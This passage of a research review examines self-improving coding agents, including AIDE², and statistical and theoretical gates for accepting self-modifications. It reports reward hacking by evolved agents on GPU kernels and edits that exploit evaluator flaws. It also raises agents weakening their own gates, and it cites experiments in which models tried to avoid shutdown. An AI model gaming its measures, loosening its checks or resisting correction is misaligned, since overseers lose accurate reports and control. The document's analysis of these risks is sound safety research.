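Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the evolved agents were more or less prone to reward hacking. They used GPU kernels, which were not among the selection tasks. Following Weco's earlier kernel study, they compared each kernel's speed in isolation with its effect on training a whole model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but either kept less than half of that speedup in training or crashed there.

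AIDE₀ did this in 55% of 38 cases, AIDE₄₇ in 39%, AIDE₈₅ in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%. The grade did not measure reward hacking on kernels, so the fall from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is encouraging. But the numbers are small. The fall was from 21 cases to 12, and AIDE₈₅ had only three fewer cases than the human-built agent, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco had given different figures in July: 63% for AIDE₀, 34% for AIDE₈₅ and 42% for the human-built agent. The order is the same, but the rates evidently depend on the details of the test.

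As in the earlier study, the measure counts as hacking honest work on operations that hardly affect training time. It also divides by all 38 cases, so an agent that never sped up a kernel would have a rate of zero. Srikanth and colleagues do not report how much each agent sped up training, which would show whether AIDE₈₅ hacked less or just achieved fewer speedups. The tests also stopped after 20 steps, while the earlier study found that the gap between proxy gains and real gains kept widening up to 100 steps.

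A natural explanation for the fall is that grading on private tests removed the reward for gaming public scores. A version that exploited the public tests would have returned solutions that scored poorly on the private ones, so the loop would have tended to reject it and keep agents that gamed the tests less.

But AIDE₈₅ also contains a much simpler possible cause. Every prompt that asks it to write code includes a reminder that a private test will score the solution and that it should prefer robust approaches. This reminder could directly change the model's behaviour on kernels. However, such prompts are not reliable, because the reviews in the earlier study reduced hacking on kernels in only two of four settings.

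Both explanations can be true, because selection on the private grade may have kept the reminder in place. But if the reminder is responsible, a developer could add it to any agent without an eight-day search, though it would help only as long as the model responded to it. Running AIDE₀ with the reminder and AIDE₈₅ without it would do much to settle the question, but Srikanth and colleagues report no such test.

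Srikanth and colleagues found that one of AIDE₈₅'s other safeguards never changed the agent's choice when they replayed it on past runs. To avoid picking a lucky outlier, the safeguard lowers each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. If the median is 0.80 and the penalty is a tenth of the distance, a candidate with 0.90 drops to 0.89 and one with 0.85 drops to 0.845, so the first still wins.

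This is an example of a wider problem with the evolved code. Srikanth and colleagues describe it as complex and hard to interpret, and they don't know which parts improve performance and which are left over from earlier steps. The grade never rewarded code that people could understand or fit into an existing product.

### The ignition test

Self-improvement can accelerate only if an improved agent is better at improving agents than the one before it. The main run did not test this, because the human-built agent made all 99 proposals. It was improving another agent, whereas the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edited their own code. Weco nonetheless announced AIDE² in July as "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement", a claim that MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) quotes.

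Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test". They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop, with another copy of AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve, and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, and the human-built agent after about 40. With only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues regard the result as inconclusive and claim only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse at the job.

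The final grades may also be a poor way to compare the two. The main run ended at 0.778, so all three figures are almost the same. Gemini 3 Flash may be unable to do much better on these tasks within the budget, whoever writes the harness, or hill climbing from AIDE₄₇ may tend to stall at about this level. In either case, a better improver's advantage could appear only in how quickly it reached that grade. A test with harder tasks, or with a stronger model in the inner loop, would leave more room for a difference.

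## What has been proved about accepting self-modifications

AIDE² adopts any rewrite that gets a higher grade, so it will sometimes adopt one that scored higher only by luck. Researchers have proposed stricter rules for accepting changes, some with proofs. The proofs concern how to rule out luck, how flexible an agent can become before its data stop being informative, and whether an automatic check can recognise every improvement. Other work models how a proxy loses its value as optimisation continues, and argues for limiting optimisation.

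### How many useless edits pass a test

Suppose an agent proposes 100 edits that make no difference, and an evaluator compares each with the current version on fresh tasks. If there are no ties, chance alone produces these results:

| Rule | Useless edits accepted, on average | Chance of accepting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 50 | almost 100% |
| Test each edit at the 5% level | 5 | 99.4% |
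| Test each edit at the 0.05% level | 0.05 | 4.9% |

A test at the 5% level accepts an edit only if a useless edit would do at least as well no more than 5% of the time. The strictest rule accepts almost no useless edits, but it also rejects more real improvements.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a test that works like a series of bets. The current and edited versions attempt the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when only the edited version is right, and halves when only the current version is right. The test accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. For a useless edit, every bet is fair, and a fair game that starts at 1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting a useless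 edit, even though it can stop at any point.

ZayxShawn tried this on small language models that revised their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, accepting every edit that raised the score led to 13 to 21 accepted edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of them brought no gain on separate questions, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run on average. However, PACE can miss part of a real improvement. When a gain of about 18 points was available, it captured 14.

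PACE limits the risk for each edit, so the number of false acceptances can still grow with the length of the run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk for the whole run. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the *k*th test has at most a chance *α*ₖ of accepting an edit that is no improvement. If these chances add up to at most *δ*, the chance of ever accepting such an edit is at most *δ*, however many tests there are. One suitable schedule is

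*α*ₖ = *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

With *δ* = 5%, the first test gets a level of 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%.

Later improvements are therefore much less likely to be accepted. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, an edit that wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version passes 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level of the tenth test. They also prove that if the evidence from any single test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of accepted edits is finite even in an endless run. The loop therefore eventually stops accepting edits, whether or not improvements remain.

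This much caution probably isn't usually worth it. In Wu and colleagues' synthetic experiments, their rule made fewer errors than testing each edit at the 5% level but ended with lower performance. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of edits that had no effect, and both rules very rarely accepted harmful ones. As a compromise, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes limiting the expected share of accepted edits that are unacceptable. *SAGE* (2026) tests each edit separately and also caps the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break. According to *TAME* (2026), SAGE reports higher final scores in all 20 of its settings than keeping every edit that raises the score.

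Real systems only partly meet the assumptions of these tests. The run-level guarantee needs valid new evidence for each edit, but most loops reuse one benchmark. PACE reused 40 questions, and ZayxShawn's theorem does not cover how earlier results on those questions influence later edits. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that an accepted edit can also change the conditions under which the agent is judged.

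Even when the assumptions hold, the tests protect only against noise. An edit that exploits a flaw in the evaluator really does score higher, so it passes easily. The tests can also make the system more likely to stall. In the earlier planner-and-worker example, a system that keeps any edit that scores higher accepts the stepping stone by luck more than a third of the time, while one that uses a test at the 5% level would accept it less than 5% of the time.

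### The two-gate rule

A self-improving agent can also make itself so flexible that it fits its data without learning anything general. Learning theory calls this flexibility "capacity". A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. A single cut on a line, with either group on either side, can sort two points in every way but not three, so its VC dimension is 2. Polynomials of degree *d*, which allow up to *d* cuts, have a VC dimension of *d* + 1.

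Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider every model that an agent could reach by following its own rule for changing itself. They prove that learning stays possible if and only if this whole family has a finite VC dimension. "Possible" means that some number of examples is enough to get close to the family's best model with high probability, whatever the source of the data. The theorem assumes that:

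- the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- the training and validation data are separate;
- the error on each example lies between 0 and 1;
- the agent changes one aspect of itself at a time, or the family covers all combinations of changes.

Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because a union of infinitely many model families can have an infinite VC dimension even when each family contains only one model and so has a VC dimension of zero.

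Their two-gate rule accepts a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The error on the validation data falls by at least 2*ε* + *τ*.
2. The new model belongs to a family that was fixed in advance and has a capacity of at most *K*.

Here *τ* is the smallest real gain worth accepting, and *ε* is the largest possible gap between validation error and true error for any model in the family. With *n* validation examples and a permitted failure probability *δ*, *ε* is roughly √((*K* + log(1/*δ*))/*n*).

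Suppose an agent fits polynomials, with *K* = 10, *ε* = 2 percentage points and *τ* = 1 point. The cap allows degrees up to 9, and the validation error has to fall by at least 5 points:

| Proposed degree | Current validation error | New validation error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 14% | Accept |
| 6 | 14% | 11% | Reject, because the fall is too small |
| 15 | 14% | 4% | Reject, because the capacity would be 16 |

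For the accepted change, the true error was at least 18% before and is at most 16% now, so it fell by at least 2 points. The change to degree 6 could have any effect from raising the true error by 1 point to lowering it by 7, so the rule rejects it and may miss an improvement. The rule also limits the total number of changes. If the true error starts at 20% and the best model in the family has an error of 8%, at most 12 changes can pass, because each lowers the true error by at least 1 point.

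The rule needs a lot of data. If the unspecified constant in the formula for *ε* is 1, this small example requires about 32,500 validation examples. For a coding agent with a fixed language model, limiting the length of the harness keeps capacity finite, because only finitely many programs fit within the limit. But with a limit of 10,000 characters, the simplest bound on capacity is about 80,000, and the formula then requires 200 million validation tasks, while SWE-bench Verified has 500.

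Real agents can therefore meet the theorem's condition easily but could hardly use the rule with these margins. They won't necessarily fail, because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, modern networks often generalise far better than worst-case bounds predict. The rule also works only if the agent cannot weaken the gates.

The two gates protect against noise and overfitting, but not against a wrong measure, because the theorem's "true error" is the average of that same measure over unlimited data. Both gates can also worsen a stall. The first rejects small improvements and temporary losses, and the second can exclude a modification that needs more capacity but would lead to later improvements.

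### Why no automatic gate is perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change. Let a program's score be 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0, and the proposed replacement runs its own copy of the gate on this same proposal. If the gate accepts, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a useless change. If the gate rejects, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

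Let *J* be the score, *p* the current program and *q* the proposed one. No program *V* that always halts can serve as a gate that outputs 1 exactly when *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). For any such *V*, there is a replacement *q* that refers to its own code and makes *V* wrong. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. A gate that makes random choices also fails if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. Hiding the gate makes such a replacement harder to build, but one still exists.

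The theorem assumes that programs may run forever and that the gate must judge all of them correctly. Real loops use time limits and try a finite number of proposals, so a gate can run each proposal up to the limit and determine its time-limited score exactly. The trick no longer works, because the replacement would run out of time before its copy of the gate finished. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee but implies little about any particular loop. A gate can also meet either half of the guarantee alone. The original Gödel machine's proof requirement, for example, avoids false acceptances but misses infinitely many improvements.

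### The drift result

A second result in the same paper is more relevant in practice because it holds with a time limit. Suppose the goal is to solve as many of ten tasks as possible, and the first program solves all ten but takes too long on each. Every round makes the program fast on one task and unable to solve another:

| Round | Solved within the limit (the score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
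|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In general, with 2*k* tasks, the measured score can rise from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. The goal never changes, the measurements contain no noise, and nothing in the program is designed to fool the gate. Every round would pass a statistical test with enough data, because the measured score really does rise.

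This is purely a case of a wrong measure, and real systems often meet the proof's main assumption. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, trains each model for only five minutes. But the proof shows only that such a sequence of changes exists, and a real loop might rarely propose changes like these.

The paper recommends occasional tests with a longer time limit. In round 3, such a test would show that the program solves only seven tasks. The loop could then return to the first program if it had kept a copy, but a rule based only on the time-limited score would start the same decline again. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

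### How a proxy loses its value

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, models what happens when the agreement between proxy and true objective weakens during optimisation. Let *g* be the change in a model's weights that would raise the true score fastest. The actual change is

*ρg* + generation noise + evaluation noise + bias,

where *ρ* is an alignment coefficient between −1 and 1. It measures how well the proxy agrees with the true objective. If the bias is negligible, the noise terms are uncorrelated and the step is small, the expected gain in the true score from a step of size *η* is at least about

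*ηρ*|*g*|² − ½*η*²*L*(*ρ*²|*g*|² + *σ*²),

where *σ*² is the total variance of the noise and *L* limits how sharply the true score can curve. The first term is the benefit of moving in the right direction. The second is the most that overshooting and noise can cost.

If *ρ* is small, the two terms balance at roughly

*ρ*_crit = *ηLσ*²/(2|*g*|²).

With *η* = 0.1, *L* = 1, |*g*|² = 1 and *σ*² = 8, the threshold for *ρ* is 0.4. At *ρ* = 0.8 the formula guarantees a gain of about 0.037, while at *ρ* = 0.2 it allows a loss of about 0.020. Below the threshold, the expected gain is negative if the curvature is as unfavourable as *L* allows, but the model may still improve if the curvature is gentler.

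Chojecki then assumes that *ρ* falls in proportion to the distance the weights move. If *ρ* starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 per unit, it reaches the threshold of 0.4 after 5 units. Halving the step size lowers the threshold to 0.2 and extends the safe distance to 7 units. Moving further safely requires raising *ρ* again with new human data or a better evaluator. This is a reason to refresh the evaluator, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does.

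Another remedy is to average the scores of *M* judges, which divides the evaluation noise by *M* if their errors are independent. If half of the noise in the example comes from evaluation, using four judges lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.25. But if all the judges overrate long answers, averaging doesn't remove that error.

Chojecki calls the decay a heuristic and doesn't measure its rate. If true quality rises in proportion to *ρ*, and *ρ* falls steadily with distance *d*, quality follows a curve of the form *d*(*α* − *βd*), the same form Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-*n* sampling. This gives the heuristic some indirect support, but their curve for reinforcement learning has a different shape, so a steady decline is at best an approximation.

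The theorem also leaves out much of the Goodhart problem because it assumes that the evaluator's bias is negligible. An evaluator that consistently rewards length violates this assumption. The proof therefore mainly covers noise, while the effect of a wrong measure is represented by the decay, which is unproved. At a local optimum, *g* is zero, so the formula guarantees no gain even with a perfect evaluator. The model also covers only small changes to weights, whereas a harness can behave very differently after one edit.

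### The argument for a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation because they can't know when it will become harmful. This is an argument that builds on other people's theorems, and it goes as follows:

1. Training never fully achieves its objective. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, the data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best available weights.
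2. The objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write down everything people want as a mathematical function.
3. Under strong optimisation, the gap between proxy and goal can make further progress on the proxy harmful. In the cases that El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka studied, this depends mainly on whether the gap has a heavier tail than the goal.
4. Nobody can measure that tail without a formal description of the goal, so nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.
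5. A capable agent has reasons to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Passing the breaking point could therefore cause an irreversible loss of control.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they establish only that a gap exists. Maier and colleagues call harmful over-optimisation a "plausible default" because the gap can grow in any respect that the proxy leaves out. Their claim is reasonable but unproved. Kwa and colleagues found scores consistent with light tails in two reward models, and a pass rate cannot have a heavy tail. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an incomplete proxy can cause serious harm without heavy tails.

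The fourth step is too strong for narrow tasks. Gao and colleagues could find the point where quality began to fall because they had a separate measure of it. A developer with a good held-out evaluation can likewise watch for a decline, without predicting when it will come, and restore an earlier version. The argument is more convincing for agents that could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed, or conceal a problem. Maier and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown. These experiments make the concern credible but don't show how likely it is in deployment.

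One proposed remedy is to stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, and another is to restrict what the model can represent. Both address a wrong measure by deliberately stopping the search, so the system also stops improving. Deciding where to stop is difficult. If nobody can locate the point where the measure fails, nobody can know whether a given margin is wide enough or how much safe improvement it gives up.
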